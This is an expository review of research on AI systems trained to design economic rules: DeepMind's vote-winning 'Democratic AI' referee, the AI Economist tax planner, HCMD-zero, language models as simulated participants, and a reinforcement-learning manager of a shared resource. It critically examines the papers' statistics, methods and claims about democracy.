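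That win is perhaps surprising, because when endowments are equal, the libertarian rule already makes giving everything the best choice for each player. If all players do so, they end with 16 coins each, and no rule can raise the group's total. Tacchetti and colleagues explain that the network paid generous players even more than the libertarian rule would. They presume that people therefore learned to contribute sooner, since they had to discover each rule by playing.

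The reported numbers are slightly inconsistent, though not enough to change which rule won. In the preprint's breakdown, the votes in HCRM's contest with the liberal egalitarian rule add up to 1,768, but the journal article calculates HCRM's share from 1,744. Using the larger total would lower that share from 54.5% to 53.8%. Only the larger total fits the journal's count of 4,776 participants in the first three experiments. The article also gives 2,508 participants for these three contests, which seems to omit the 776 people who voted on the strict egalitarian rule.

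The contest with the strict egalitarian rule may have been the least fair of the three. During the opening ten rounds of equal splitting, these players had often learned to hold back contributions before they met the referees they would vote on. The strict egalitarian "referee" then gave them ten more rounds of equal splitting. The screens showed each player's earnings before and after the referee's decision, and the two were always identical, so some people may have voted against this referee because it appeared to do nothing. In a control, players also experienced the libertarian rule before meeting the referees. The researchers report that people still preferred HCRM, but they don't give the figures.

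The virtual players' votes were good enough to train a popular rule, and they correctly predicted the winner in 14 of the 15 cells. The exception was the most unequal condition, where they gave HCRM 51.3% against the liberal egalitarian rule, but HCRM lost the human vote. In most other cells, they predicted a closer vote than the real one. With equal endowments, for example, they gave HCRM about 52% against the libertarian rule.

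### The rule it found

HCRM mostly follows the liberal egalitarian idea of paying people by the fraction of their endowment that they give. The main difference is that HCRM returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their endowment (Koster et al.).

If the head player in the earlier round with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 gives only 2 coins while the tail players give everything, the fund is 22.4 coins and the liberal egalitarian rule pays the head player 1.4. HCRM would pay the head player next to nothing, so he or she would lose almost all of the 2 coins. A head player who wants a worthwhile return has to give substantially more.

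The threshold can't be absolute, though, because the network has to pay out the whole fund in every round. If all four players gave a quarter of their coins, they couldn't all get nothing. Whatever HCRM withholds from one player goes to the others, so players compete to give a larger fraction than the rest. This differs from a fine, which would take money out of the group.

The network has no memory, so giving nothing in round 3 doesn't affect how it treats a player in round 4. It also treats the four seats alike, so it can't learn a rule such as "never pay player 2". But it does receive the endowments, which show which player is the head in an unequal game.

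Koster and colleagues plotted the total return and the Gini coefficient of every game and found that HCRM struck a good balance between wealth and equality compared with its rivals. They also write that the network "effectively discovers" that people in social dilemmas prefer rules that punish free riders. The experiment supports this only indirectly. The simulated votes depended entirely on payouts, so the network could not learn whether people enjoy seeing free riders punished. It learned that paying low contributors little raised the relative payouts of enough players to win their votes. People may have liked the rule because it punished free riders or simply because of the money they received.

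After voting, players answered seven questions about the two referees, such as which one was fairer and which would lead to everyone doing better. According to the preprint by Koster and colleagues, by far the best predictor of a vote was the answer to which referee would make "you individually" do better. Answers about fairness, encouraging collaboration and benefiting the majority also predicted votes, but answers about leniency did not. The researchers conclude that people voted mostly, though not only, out of self-interest. Players may also have given answers that justified the vote they had just cast, which would inflate all of these links.

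The difference in relative payout between the two rules predicted how people voted whichever rival was on offer, whereas the absolute number of coins helped to predict votes only when the rival was the libertarian or liberal egalitarian rule. People seem to have judged what they received relative to what they had started with. Adding inequality or the other players' payouts to the model made it fit less well.

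Surprisingly, players rated HCRM as more transparent and predictable than the strict egalitarian rule, even though an equal split is simpler. They may have meant that their own result was easier to predict. If all four players give the same amount, three quarters of each player's payout under an equal split comes from what the other three decide to give, whereas under HCRM, giving a large fraction reliably brings a good return.

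### Majorities and minorities

A rule trained to win votes may neglect people who are outnumbered, and the total vote can hide this. If 65% of the tails but only 25% of the heads voted for a rule, it would still get 55% of the vote, about what HCRM got against its closest rival.

Koster and colleagues raise this danger themselves, by its traditional name, the "tyranny of the majority". They reply that it is less serious in their game because the outnumbered player is the rich one, as in most real societies, but they accept that the method could harm other minorities if applied generally. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective, as constitutions do in law. In the preprint, they mention hard or soft constraints of this kind but take no position on whether to use them. In their announcement on DeepMind's website, they say that more work is needed on how to weigh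 majorities against minorities.

Their reply is reasonable for this game, but the head player is protected because the group needs the head's coins. When the researchers trained a referee on simulated self-interested players, it paid mostly the tails, the heads soon stopped contributing, and the referee lost the vote. Many minorities lack this protection, since a majority that can prosper without their cooperation does not have the same reason to hold back.

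The experiments also never included a poor minority. In both training and testing, one player had 10 coins and the other three had 10 or fewer. The virtual players learned partly from games with endowments of 10, 9, 8 and 3, but these made up only 300 of the 4,809 training games. The voting formula might favour a poor minority, since a player with 3 coins needs fewer extra coins to change their vote.

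People with minority opinions would fare worse. The virtual players differ in wealth and in how they play, but they all vote on referees by the same formula. None would accept a lower payout for a more equal result, so the network can't learn to satisfy people who would.

In their 2025 review, Tacchetti and colleagues describe this as a problem of "group alignment", which is how to choose a policy when the people it affects disagree. They point out that researchers choose whom to ask and how to combine the answers before any training begins. In Democratic AI, the answers came from users of crowdsourcing websites, and every vote counted equally. They say this risks shutting out people with legitimate minority views. They suggest choosing participants more carefully, developing more sophisticated voting rules, and using algorithms to draw representative panels by lot. Each would change whose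 views count and by how much, so someone would still have to decide which version is fair.

### Does a vote make it democratic?

Three months after the study appeared, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, objected to the name "Democratic AI", arguing that democracy involves much more than finding the most popular policy. They don't dispute the quality of the research, which they describe as "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning". They make similar complaints about projects that let citizens specify an algorithm's goals or that call open-source code democratisation.

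They support this with several theories of democracy. For Joseph Schumpeter, the people's main job is to choose between leaders who compete for their votes and then govern. Robert Dahl stressed the groups and organisations through which people make themselves heard. Jürgen Habermas's deliberative tradition has citizens exchange arguments and perhaps change their minds, so a decision should depend on the better argument rather than on who has more power or money. Chantal Mouffe replied that politics also involves conflict, emotion and identity, and that some disagreements can't or shouldn't be reconciled.

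The criticism is strongest on deliberation. Players in the referee game saw charts of coins and then voted. They couldn't propose a rule or argue for one, and the researchers chose both candidates. Training leaves out argument even more completely, because a virtual player's vote is calculated from its payouts, and the formula can't represent players persuading each other that effort matters more than need.

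Schumpeter's theory seems a much weaker basis for the objection than Habermas's. Sætra and colleagues are right that the game leaves out leadership, since neither referee sets goals or responds to events beyond the latest round. But the two referees compete for votes, and voters judge them by results, which is fairly close to Schumpeter's picture of an election.

Koster and colleagues wrote that their results don't support "AI government" and that Democratic AI is a way to research policies, not to implement them. Elected representatives would still decide what to adopt. In the preprint, they add that researchers keep some control by choosing the rival rules and by examining the network's rule before anyone uses it. Oliver Hauser, a co-author, called the approach "only a prototype" in the University of Exeter's *‘Democratic AI’ makes more favoured economic policy decisions*.

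These assurances address the worry about who would hold power, but not the objection to the name. Sætra and colleagues fear that the label "Democratic AI" will lead the public to think the system is actually democratic, and that such language makes it easier to introduce rule by experts. They add that "oligarchic" would be more accurate if the companies with the data and computing power ended up in control. Leaving the final choice to elected politicians helps only if they can tell which alternatives the system never considered.

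In the 2025 review, Tacchetti and colleagues, five of whom had worked on the original study, cite the critique and largely accept it, agreeing that training on votes gives "only a limited version of democracy". They list deliberation, institutions and representative leadership as the missing parts. They also say that such rules aren't ready for real-world use, particularly for sensitive matters such as redistribution.

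One merit of the method is that its way of combining people's preferences is explicit. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that many machine-learning systems already turn conflicting preferences into collective decisions, often without anyone examining the values involved. In Democratic AI, critics can see that each vote counts equally and that the simulated votes depend on relative payouts, and they can object to either.

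Later work measures a broader range of outcomes. For instance, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* also reports how many players stay included under an allocation rule. Tacchetti and colleagues hope that language models can bring in deliberation by helping people with different views find statements they can agree on. Combining that with a referee like HCRM would require a new model of voters, because in the present one, nothing anyone says can change a vote.

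## Training a rule designer with and without data from people

Koster and colleagues collected thousands of human games to train HCRM. If people in such games simply learn to earn as much as they can, the human data was unnecessary, because a rule designer could be trained on simulated players who do the same. Researchers at the software company Salesforce had already trained one this way in 2020.

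### Taxes learned from simulated workers

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a social planner, which sets taxes, together with the workers it taxes. Four simulated workers build houses from wood and stone that they have gathered or bought. A worker earns between 11.3 and 22.2 coins per house, depending on its skill. Its reward rises with its coins, though each extra coin adds a little less, and falls with its effort. Ten times per game, the social planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the workers get the revenue back in equal shares.

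The planner's own reward is equality multiplied by total income,

$$\left(1-\frac{N}{N-1}\,G\right)\times(x_1+x_2+\dots+x_N),$$

where $N$ is the number of workers, $x_i$ is what worker $i$ has after tax and $G$ is the Gini coefficient of these amounts. Suppose the four workers have 1,000 coins between them and a Gini coefficient of 0.3. Equality is then 0.6 and the planner scores 600. A tax that shrinks the total to 900 coins but halves the Gini coefficient raises equality to 0.8 and the score to 720.

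Training the planner and the workers at the same time is difficult because every change in the tax changes which work pays. An untrained planner sets rates more or less at random, and workers who repeatedly face very high rates may learn that no work is worth doing. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then introduced taxes capped at 10% and gradually raised the cap to 100%.

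In simulation, the planner scored 16% higher than the next-best method, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. That formula calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. Compared with having no taxes, the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered total income by 11%. It still scored highest even though the workers learned to reduce their tax bills by alternating between high and low incomes.

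### The same taxes with human workers

Zheng and colleagues then tried the taxes on people in the United States recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants came from a pool of about 300 who had practised the game in rounds that didn't mention taxes. Groups of four played up to four five-minute games in random order, each with a different tax system: no taxes, US federal rates, the Saez rates or an AI schedule. Participants received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10, based on their coins after tax and the effort they had spent. They earned $11.26 on average for a session of about half an hour.

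The researchers had to change the game considerably to make it playable for people.

| | Simulated workers | Human workers |
|---|---|---|
| Trade in wood and stone | Yes | No, because no trading screen proved usable enough |
| What costs effort | Moving, gathering, trading, building | Building only |
| AI tax | Rates can change in each of ten tax periods | One fixed schedule |
| Income brackets | Original limits | Limits cut to a third, because people earned less |

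The AI tax schedule did about as well with people as the Saez rates, measured by equality multiplied by income. Zheng and colleagues write in their main text that it also beat the US federal rates, but in their chart caption they call the two competitive and report a significant lead only over no taxes.

The AI schedule did beat all three rivals significantly on another measure, the sum of the players' rewards weighted towards players with fewer coins. A player who ends with 100 coins counts four times as much as one who ends with 400. However, Zheng and colleagues hadn't trained the planner to maximise this measure, and they report it for a different batch of games than the equality-and-income result.

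The planner that led Saez by 16% in simulation could change its rates during the game, but the participants played under a fixed schedule. Zheng and colleagues describe that schedule as competitive with Saez in simulation too, and on the planner's own measure it did about as well with people as the simulation had suggested. The lack of a 16% lead with people therefore isn't good evidence that the simulation was wrong. The experiment didn't test how the adaptive planner would do with people.

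The analysis also has weaknesses. The two batches had 58 and 57 participants, who played 125 games in all. Zheng and colleagues dropped the 14 games in which the group earned less than 1,000 coins, because some players had lost their connection or hadn't moved. But total income was one of the outcomes they measured, so this cut-off could also remove games in which a tax had discouraged people from working. In the first batch, they treated each participant as separate evidence, although all four players in a game share one score for equality and income. This can make a difference look more certain than it is.

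People also blocked one another's way to the wood and stone, and some found ways to trap others in corners. The simulated workers hadn't learned to do this. Zheng and colleagues think people did this partly because they couldn't trade. Simulated workers could profit from trading with one another, so they had less reason to shut others out. The blocking made total income vary widely from game to game, which made differences between the taxes harder to detect.

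The closing survey asked about strategy, confusion and slow connections, but not about which tax people preferred. They might not have liked the planner's choices. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that its rates in the original simulations were above 50% at every income level and reached 80% for lower earners, which few governments would consider. (The lower earners still came out ahead in the simulation, because they received more from the equal shares than they paid in.)

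In their revision of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) reported a 12% lead over Saez in one four-worker world. They said they considered only rational behaviour, and the main results they listed all came from simulations.

### Self-interested players in the investment game

The Democratic AI project included a more direct test. Koster and colleagues trained a second referee the same way as HCRM, but replaced the virtual players, which imitate people, with simulated players that try to maximise their own return. They call the resulting rule the rational mechanism.

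Each of these rational players has a number $g_i$, its "generosity", which sets how much of its endowment $e_i$ it contributes:

$$c_i = \frac{e_i}{1+\exp(-g_i)}.$$

At a generosity of 0, the player gives half. After each round, it changes its generosity in whichever direction would have raised its own return,

$$g_i^{\text{new}} = g_i + \alpha_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial g_i}\,(y_i + e_i - c_i),$$

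where $y_i$ is its payout and $\alpha_i$ is its learning rate. The player therefore gives less in the next round under an equal split and more under the libertarian rule. The players know the referee's rule exactly, which real participants had to discover by playing, and they assume that the other three won't change what they give.

The rational mechanism still relied on some human data, though. According to the preprint by Koster and colleagues, the rational players voted by the same formula as the virtual players, a formula the researchers had based on real votes, so that the rational mechanism wouldn't be at an unfair disadvantage. The experiment therefore tests whether a designer needs data on how people contribute, but not whether it needs data on how they vote.

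A new group of 736 people played under both rules, and 57.2% voted for HCRM (p < .001). The preprint breaks the votes down by endowment.

| Endowments (head, then tails) | Votes for HCRM | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 82 of 148 | 55.4% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 74 of 144 | 51.4% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 96 of 144 | 66.7% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 98 of 152 | 64.5% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 71 of 148 | 47.9% |

With unequal endowments, the rational mechanism paid mostly the tail players, who had three of the four votes in the election. The head players quickly stopped contributing, which left less money for everyone, and the groups' surplus was significantly lower than under HCRM.

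It's odd that practising with selfish players led to this mistake, since a selfish player has every reason to stop paying into a fund that returns almost nothing. The formula for contributions may partly explain this. Its curve is nearly flat close to zero, so a rational player that has stopped giving hardly reacts when the referee offers better terms. Training with such players therefore gives a network little reward for trying to win back a head player who has quit. This is a guess based on the formula, and Koster and colleagues don't report testing it.

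HCRM's lead also came mostly from two of the five conditions, the games in which the tails had 6 or 8 coins. It got 53 more votes than half the total, and 46 of them came from those games. When the tails had 4 coins, the two rules were practically level, so human data didn't help equally even among the unequal games.

Koster and colleagues conclude that human data "may be crucial". The caution is appropriate because they showed only that imitations of people were better training partners than one model of self-interest. A better model of self-interest might have closed the gap. The researchers tried other settings for the learning rate and the initial generosity, but they compared the resulting rules on other rational players and tested only one of them with people.

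The two rules performed equally well when everyone started with the same amount, which suggests that rational models may describe people well in that case. But almost any player who wants more coins will respond well to a rule that rewards contributions when endowments are equal, so both networks could have learned such a rule even if the rational players were poor imitations of people.

Tacchetti and colleagues describe a counterexample from the same game, a planner that trained only on simulated players, in two nested loops. In the inner loop, a fresh set of players adapts quickly to the current rule. In the outer loop, the planner changes the rule slowly, based on the responses of many such sets. The rule it learned encouraged contributions from the simulated players and also from new groups of people who played for money. So a designer can sometimes learn a useful rule without human game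 records, at least when the goal is to raise contributions. Winning votes may be harder, because the coins also have to reach the right players.

### People as rule designers

Koster and colleagues also tested whether people could do the referee's job. They recruited 61 people who had played the game before and paid them £2 for every vote they won. The endowments were always 10, 4, 4 and 4. The researchers chose this condition because it was one of the hardest for HCRM and because the referee must satisfy both the head, who can contribute more than any other player, and the tails, who together have most of the votes.

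The training took 30 to 60 minutes. The referees worked through a tutorial, took a 14-question quiz and then divided the fund in three ten-round games with virtual players. After each game, they learned how many virtual votes they had won. Before the real game, they took the quiz again, scoring 94.6% on average, and played five more practice rounds.

Each referee then served a new group of four players. These 244 players also played a game under HCRM, which got 62.4% of the votes according to the journal article and 63.3% according to the preprint. Some players dropped out, but HCRM's share was almost the same, 62.2%, in the 43 games that all four players finished.

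The human referees' payouts depended too little on what players gave. They were more reluctant than HCRM to give the head a low payout, and they didn't reward tails enough for contributing a large share of their coins. A tail who gives all 4 coins sacrifices more than a head who gives 4 out of 10, but a referee who looks mainly at the number of coins could easily treat them alike.

The referees had an advantage over HCRM because they could remember earlier rounds and punish a player who kept free riding. To keep HCRM from winning by being faster, the researchers delayed its decisions by times taken from human referees in a pilot. HCRM ended up taking 40 seconds per decision, compared with 33 for the referees in the experiment.

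The referees had only three full games to learn from, while the HCRM network went through 10,000 updates. Koster and colleagues reply that people bring a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair sharing. But an hour of training doesn't make someone an expert in this game, and the result might be different for people who had studied it for weeks or could test their ideas with a calculator.

The referees might also have done better with a simple formula than with their own judgment. HCRM got only 52% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule with the same endowments, so a referee who applied that rule in every round would probably have come close to a tie with HCRM. If so, the experiment is better evidence of how hard it is to divide money repeatedly by eye than of whether people can devise good rules.

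The players didn't know which referee was human. Koster and colleagues think some might have preferred the human if they had known, so the vote measures which payouts players preferred and doesn't show whether people would accept a machine as referee.

### Elections against a copy

HCRM had needed a lot of human data and a carefully chosen rival. Later in 2022, several of the same researchers tried to reduce the first requirement and remove the second. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, start with a random rule and improve it in repeated cycles:

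1. Groups of four play two games under the current rule and vote for the one they preferred.
2. The researchers fit models of how people contribute and vote to all the games so far.
3. The network trains on these models by competing for votes against a copy of itself. Its new rule goes to the next groups of people.

Having people vote between two games with the same rule is useful because people don't play the same way twice, so the games turn out differently. In one game, the head might give generously and everyone might do well, while in the other, the head might hold back. The votes show which outcomes people like, and the network can learn a rule that makes those outcomes more common.

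The model of voting is also less restrictive than the one behind HCRM, which used only a player's payouts relative to their endowment. The new model receives all four players' endowments, contributions and payouts in all ten rounds and learns from the data how much each matters, so in principle it can represent voters who care about what the others get.

Training against a copy suits this contest better than it suited Overcooked, where it prepared agents poorly for human partners. Each election has four votes, so every vote for one rule is a vote lost by the other. The contest between the rules is therefore zero-sum, like chess, even though the players under those rules still share some interests. But the votes come from the models of people, so success against the copy is only as meaningful as those models are accurate.

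Balaguer and colleagues ran seven cycles with 1,656 people, at a total cost of about $40,000. They stopped when further training no longer produced a rule that won noticeably more simulated votes. The data came to 1,242 ten-round games, about a quarter of the 4,809 used for HCRM.

In a final test with new participants, the rule got 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, close to HCRM's 54.5%. But the result narrowly missed the usual .05 threshold for significance (p < .06). Balaguer and colleagues, and later Tacchetti and colleagues, describe the rule as more popular than its rival, which slightly overstates this evidence. The two rules also produced similar contributions and a similar balance between wealth and equality.

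HCMD-zero's rule resembles HCRM's. It too returns very little to players who give only a small fraction of their endowment, and it became stricter during training. In one case where the tails had 8 coins each and gave only 2, a head who gave nothing received about 17% of the fund after four cycles and 6.1% after seven. HCRM's designers had chosen its rival and assumed that votes depend on relative payouts. HCMD-zero's training produced a similar rule without either choice, so the low return to free riders probably doesn't depend on those choices.

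### Why the models of people went out of date

Balaguer and colleagues tested how well the models from each cycle predicted data from later cycles. Each model's predictions got progressively worse as the rule changed. When predicting contributions in the fourth cycle, the model from the second cycle had an error 23.3% higher than the model from the fourth, and the model from the third had an error 13.8% higher.

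This happened because people respond to the rule they play under. Under a random rule, players who give more don't reliably receive more, so the first records can't show how people behave when they do. When a later rule starts to withhold money from low contributors, some players will contribute more to avoid losing it. A model trained only on the earlier games must extrapolate to predict how many will do so and how quickly.

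Part of the difference between 23.3% and 13.8% arose because the third-cycle model had also learned from more games. The fourth-cycle model was tested on data it had already seen, which makes the earlier models look worse by comparison. But the amount of training data can't explain why a single model kept getting worse from one data set to the next, so people's behaviour probably changed.

The researchers limited training to 2,000 updates in every cycle but the last, which used 10,000, because a long run could have taken the rule too far from anything people had experienced. However, shorter runs require more cycles, and each cycle requires new participants.

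People also have to play under unfinished rules. In this game, a bad rule costs someone a small part of their bonus, but a government couldn't reasonably try out a random tax to see how people react. Balaguer and colleagues suggest starting from a rule trained in simulation, and Tacchetti and colleagues suggest starting from one that would be best for rational players. Starting with simulated players would spare people the worst early rules, and training on human data would then correct the remaining mistakes.

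### Language models as stand-ins for participants

A language model that behaved like a person could avoid much of this cost, because it could play under a new rule as soon as the designer proposed it. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested how closely such models match people in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. They had nine open-weight models repeat an earlier experiment in which hundreds of people played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network.

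In every round, each player chooses one action towards all its neighbours. When two neighbours both cooperate, each earns 7 points. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator earns nothing. If both defect, neither earns anything. The researchers called the actions "green" and "brown" so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In a control version of each network, players' neighbours changed every round.

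The nine models differed widely in how much they cooperated, so a researcher's choice of model can change the result. Llama 4 came closest to the human average on the grid, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used it for the main comparison. As in the human groups, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and it reached similar levels in the two fixed networks. The match on the grid isn't entirely independent evidence, though, because the researchers chose Llama 4 based on its results there.

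Individual players matched less well. The table shows how often the average player cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

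On the grid with changing neighbours, people differed from one another more than four times as much as the copies of Llama 4 did. A group of these copies would contain few of the habitual free riders or very generous players that a rule has to handle in a human group.

The copies also reacted to their neighbours differently than people did. In the fixed networks, people became steadily more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had done so in the previous round, and their response depended on whether they had just cooperated themselves. The model often reacted more sharply. On the fixed grid, when it had just defected, it became less likely to cooperate if more of its neighbours had cooperated. When it had just cooperated, its chance of cooperating again typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points.

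For a rule designer, this mismatch is probably more serious than an error in the average. A new rule changes what each player gains by giving, so the designer has to predict how individuals will react. The rational mechanism failed because of how one player in each group reacted.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that language models can't currently replace human experiments, although models checked against human data could help explore situations that are hard to study with people. They tested one game and a particular set of models, such as Llama 4 and Qwen3, and newer models may do better. The models also received only the rules and the latest results, whereas Koster and colleagues had fitted their virtual players to thousands of human games. When Ferraz de Arruda's team replaced a fifth of the model copies with players that chose at random, some measures moved closer to the human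 data, but the remaining copies still didn't respond to their neighbours as people do.

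## A shared pool: an AI manager that allocates resources to people

Players in the referee game received new coins every round, so a selfish round did no lasting damage. But in a fishery or a forest, whatever people take this year reduces what can grow back by next year. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, built a game around such a resource and trained an agent to decide how much of it each player received. They also summarised the agent's behaviour in a one-line formula, which people rated more highly than the agent.

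### The game

Players see the resource as a field of flowers run by a "manager." The field starts with 200 flowers, its maximum. In each round, the manager divides the flowers among four players and may leave some in the field. Each flower becomes a coin, and the players choose how many to keep and how many to return. Each returned coin adds 1.4 flowers to the field. Once the field is empty, nothing can grow and nobody earns any more.

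*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024, preprint) shows one such round. The manager gives each of the four players 50 flowers. One player returns 28 coins, another returns 14 and the other two return nothing. That puts 1.4 × 42 = 58.8 flowers back, so the field loses more than two thirds of its flowers in one round.

How much do players have to return to keep the field steady? Suppose the manager hands out all $R$ flowers and the players together return a fraction $f$ of them. The next round then starts with

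$$R_{\text{next}} = 1.4\,f\,R,$$

which equals $R$ when $f$ is 1/1.4, or about 71%. The players can therefore keep 29% for as long as the game lasts. From a full field, that gives the group 57 coins a round, or about 14 each. If they return only 60%, the field shrinks by 16% a round and falls from 200 flowers to 35 in ten rounds. Returning more than 71% of a full field is wasteful too, because the extra flowers don't fit.

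If everyone keeps everything in the first round, they get 50 coins each and the game ends. If they keep 29% each round instead, each of them earns more than that within four rounds.

Much research on shared resources, following the work of Elinor Ostrom, is about how users can manage a resource themselves, for example by talking, voting or punishing one another. The players here could do none of this, and they couldn't take flowers freely, as people can in the classic version of the problem. The manager's offers work like fishing quotas and are its only way to influence the players.

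In the first three experiments, each game lasted 40 rounds, but the researchers didn't tell the players that. They also based the bonus only on the rounds up to a randomly chosen one, which made it risky to wait until the end to take a large amount.

### Why the two obvious rules fail

The manager could split the field equally, or it could give each player a share in proportion to what they returned in the last round. Koster and colleagues combined the two in one formula,

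$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{c_1+c_2+c_3+c_4},$$

where $e_i$ is the offer to player $i$, $c_i$ is what that player returned last time and $w$ is the weight on equal shares. The equal rule has $w = 1$, the proportional rule has $w = 0$, and a "mixed" rule has $w = 0.5$. After the round in the preprint, they would divide the remaining 58.8 flowers like this:

| Player's last return | Equal | Mixed | Proportional |
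|---|---|---|---|
| 28 coins | 14.7 | 27.0 | 39.2 |
| 14 coins | 14.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Nothing (two players) | 14.7 each | 7.4 each | 0 |

The equal rule encourages free riding, as it did in the referee game. A player who returns a coin gets only 0.35 flowers for it in the next round. If everyone returns 71% from then on, the extra flowers stay in the field and the player keeps about 0.1 coin from them every round, so it takes ten rounds to recover the coin. If the others take too much, the extra flowers disappear before then.

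The proportional rule removes this temptation. As long as the field isn't full, the formula gives each player exactly 1.4 times what they returned, as if all four had private plots, so a player who keeps too much reduces only their own later allocations.

The drawback is that the rule can shut a player out permanently. Someone who returns nothing in one round gets no flowers in the next, so they have nothing to return from then on. This can also happen gradually. If a player returns 60% every round, their offers shrink by 16% a round, and an offer that began at 50 flowers falls below one after 23 rounds. Players can return only whole coins, so from that point they can't return anything. Koster and colleagues found that the rule often left a single player in control of the field, with nobody else to cooperate with.

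### Training the manager

As in the Democratic AI study, the researchers trained the agent on virtual players. They fitted these players to 537 recorded games, of which 234 used early prototypes of the agent and the rest used random splits or various values of $w$. Each virtual player receives the four current offers, the four previous returns and the size of the field, and predicts what fraction of its offer a person would return. It also has a memory, so its predictions can depend on earlier rounds.

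The researchers chose the virtual players only partly for how well they imitated people. From the snapshots saved during training, they picked four that produced a high surplus under the hand-written rules and a low one under random splits. This selection could make the simulated groups respond more to good management than real groups do, so the later tests with people were an important check.

The manager is another network with a memory. It receives the previous offers and returns and the size of the field, and outputs five shares that add up to one: one for each player and one to leave in the field. The researchers trained it to maximise

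$$\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\,(e_{i,t}-c_{i,t}),$$

the coins that all players keep over all rounds, which is the surplus.

The referee in Democratic AI learned from votes, so it had to please at least some of the players. This manager's objective depends only on how many coins players keep, not on which players keep them. One player who looks after a full field alone can keep 57 coins a round, the same total as four players sharing it. The objective therefore doesn't reward the manager for keeping all four in the game or for being popular.

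The researchers say the memory is an important advance on their earlier work, but a version they trained without it performed only slightly worse.

### The first experiment

Koster and colleagues then recruited 640 new people in 160 groups, 40 for each of the three formula rules and 40 for the agent.

| Manager | Gini coefficient of players' earnings | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players |
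|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | about 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | about 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| Agent | just over 0.2 | 65% | probably 55% |

For comparison, the Gini coefficient is 0.25 if three players earn the same and the fourth earns nothing, and 0.5 if two earn the same and two earn nothing. The low values for the equal and mixed rules are not a sign of success, because most of these groups ruined the field early and everyone ended up with little.

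The agent produced the highest surplus, about 150% more than the proportional rule, the best of the other three managers (p = .001). The size of the gap varied a lot between groups, though. Based on the test statistic, if you picked one game under each of these two managers at random, the agent's group would have earned more about 71% of the time.

The last figure in the table is uncertain because the paper's wording is ambiguous. The researchers report that 65% of the agent's games lasted and that "55% of these" had all four players. But 65% of 40 games is 26, and 55% of 26 isn't a whole number, so they probably mean 55% of all 40 games, which is 22. If they mean 55% of the 26, the figure would be about 14, hardly more than the mixed rule's 12. The average number of players still receiving flowers doesn't show which reading is right, because on that measure the agent did significantly better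 than the equal and proportional rules but not the mixed rule.

Groups that earned more were also more unequal under the proportional rule, but more equal in the agent's games that lasted to the end (a correlation of −0.5). The researchers find this striking because they hadn't trained the agent to promote equality. This may be because people tend to return too little when several of them have to cooperate, so a group that keeps all four players and still fills the field has solved a harder problem and has more to share.

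### What the agent learned

The agent divided the flowers more equally when the field was full and favoured the players who returned the most when flowers were scarce. To check that it was responding to how full the field was, Koster and colleagues gave it false readings in games with virtual players. When they told it the field had only a tenth of its actual number of flowers, its offers became about as unequal as those of the proportional rule. When they exaggerated the number, its offers became more equal.

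The AI manager also excluded players, as the proportional rule does, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a more generous offer. The researchers compare this to "generous tit-for-tat", a successful strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player punishes a selfish move but is quick to forgive. The offer has to be generous because a player who gets only two or three flowers can't do much to refill the field, even if they cooperate fully.

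Koster and colleagues also argue that the agent coaxes people into returning more, because its offers are linked more closely to what players return in the same round than to what they returned before. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody can return more than they receive, so large offers will go with large returns even if the player's attitude hasn't changed. The link does show that the agent isn't simply rewarding people for their last return.

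### A formula that imitates it

A network's decisions are hard to explain to the people they affect, so the researchers wrote a simpler rule with the same main habit. It uses the formula from before, but the weight on equal shares now depends on how full the field is:

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{k}.$$

They tried about a hundred values of $k$ on the virtual players and kept 22, which produced the highest surplus. With such a high power, the weight drops steeply as soon as the field is less than full.

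| Flowers in the field | Weight on equal shares | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

The rule is essentially proportional until the field is nearly full, and then it gives all excluded players enough flowers to take part again. When the field holds fewer than about 169 flowers, an excluded player gets less than one flower and can't return anything.

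Suppose two of the four players keep all their flowers in the first round and the other two return 71%. The field drops to 100, and the two free riders get almost nothing. If the other two now return 80% of their flowers, the field grows by 12% a round and is almost full again after six rounds. The free riders then get another chance. With a lower power, they would have got flowers much sooner, when the field couldn't yet withstand the loss and their offers were too small to be useful.

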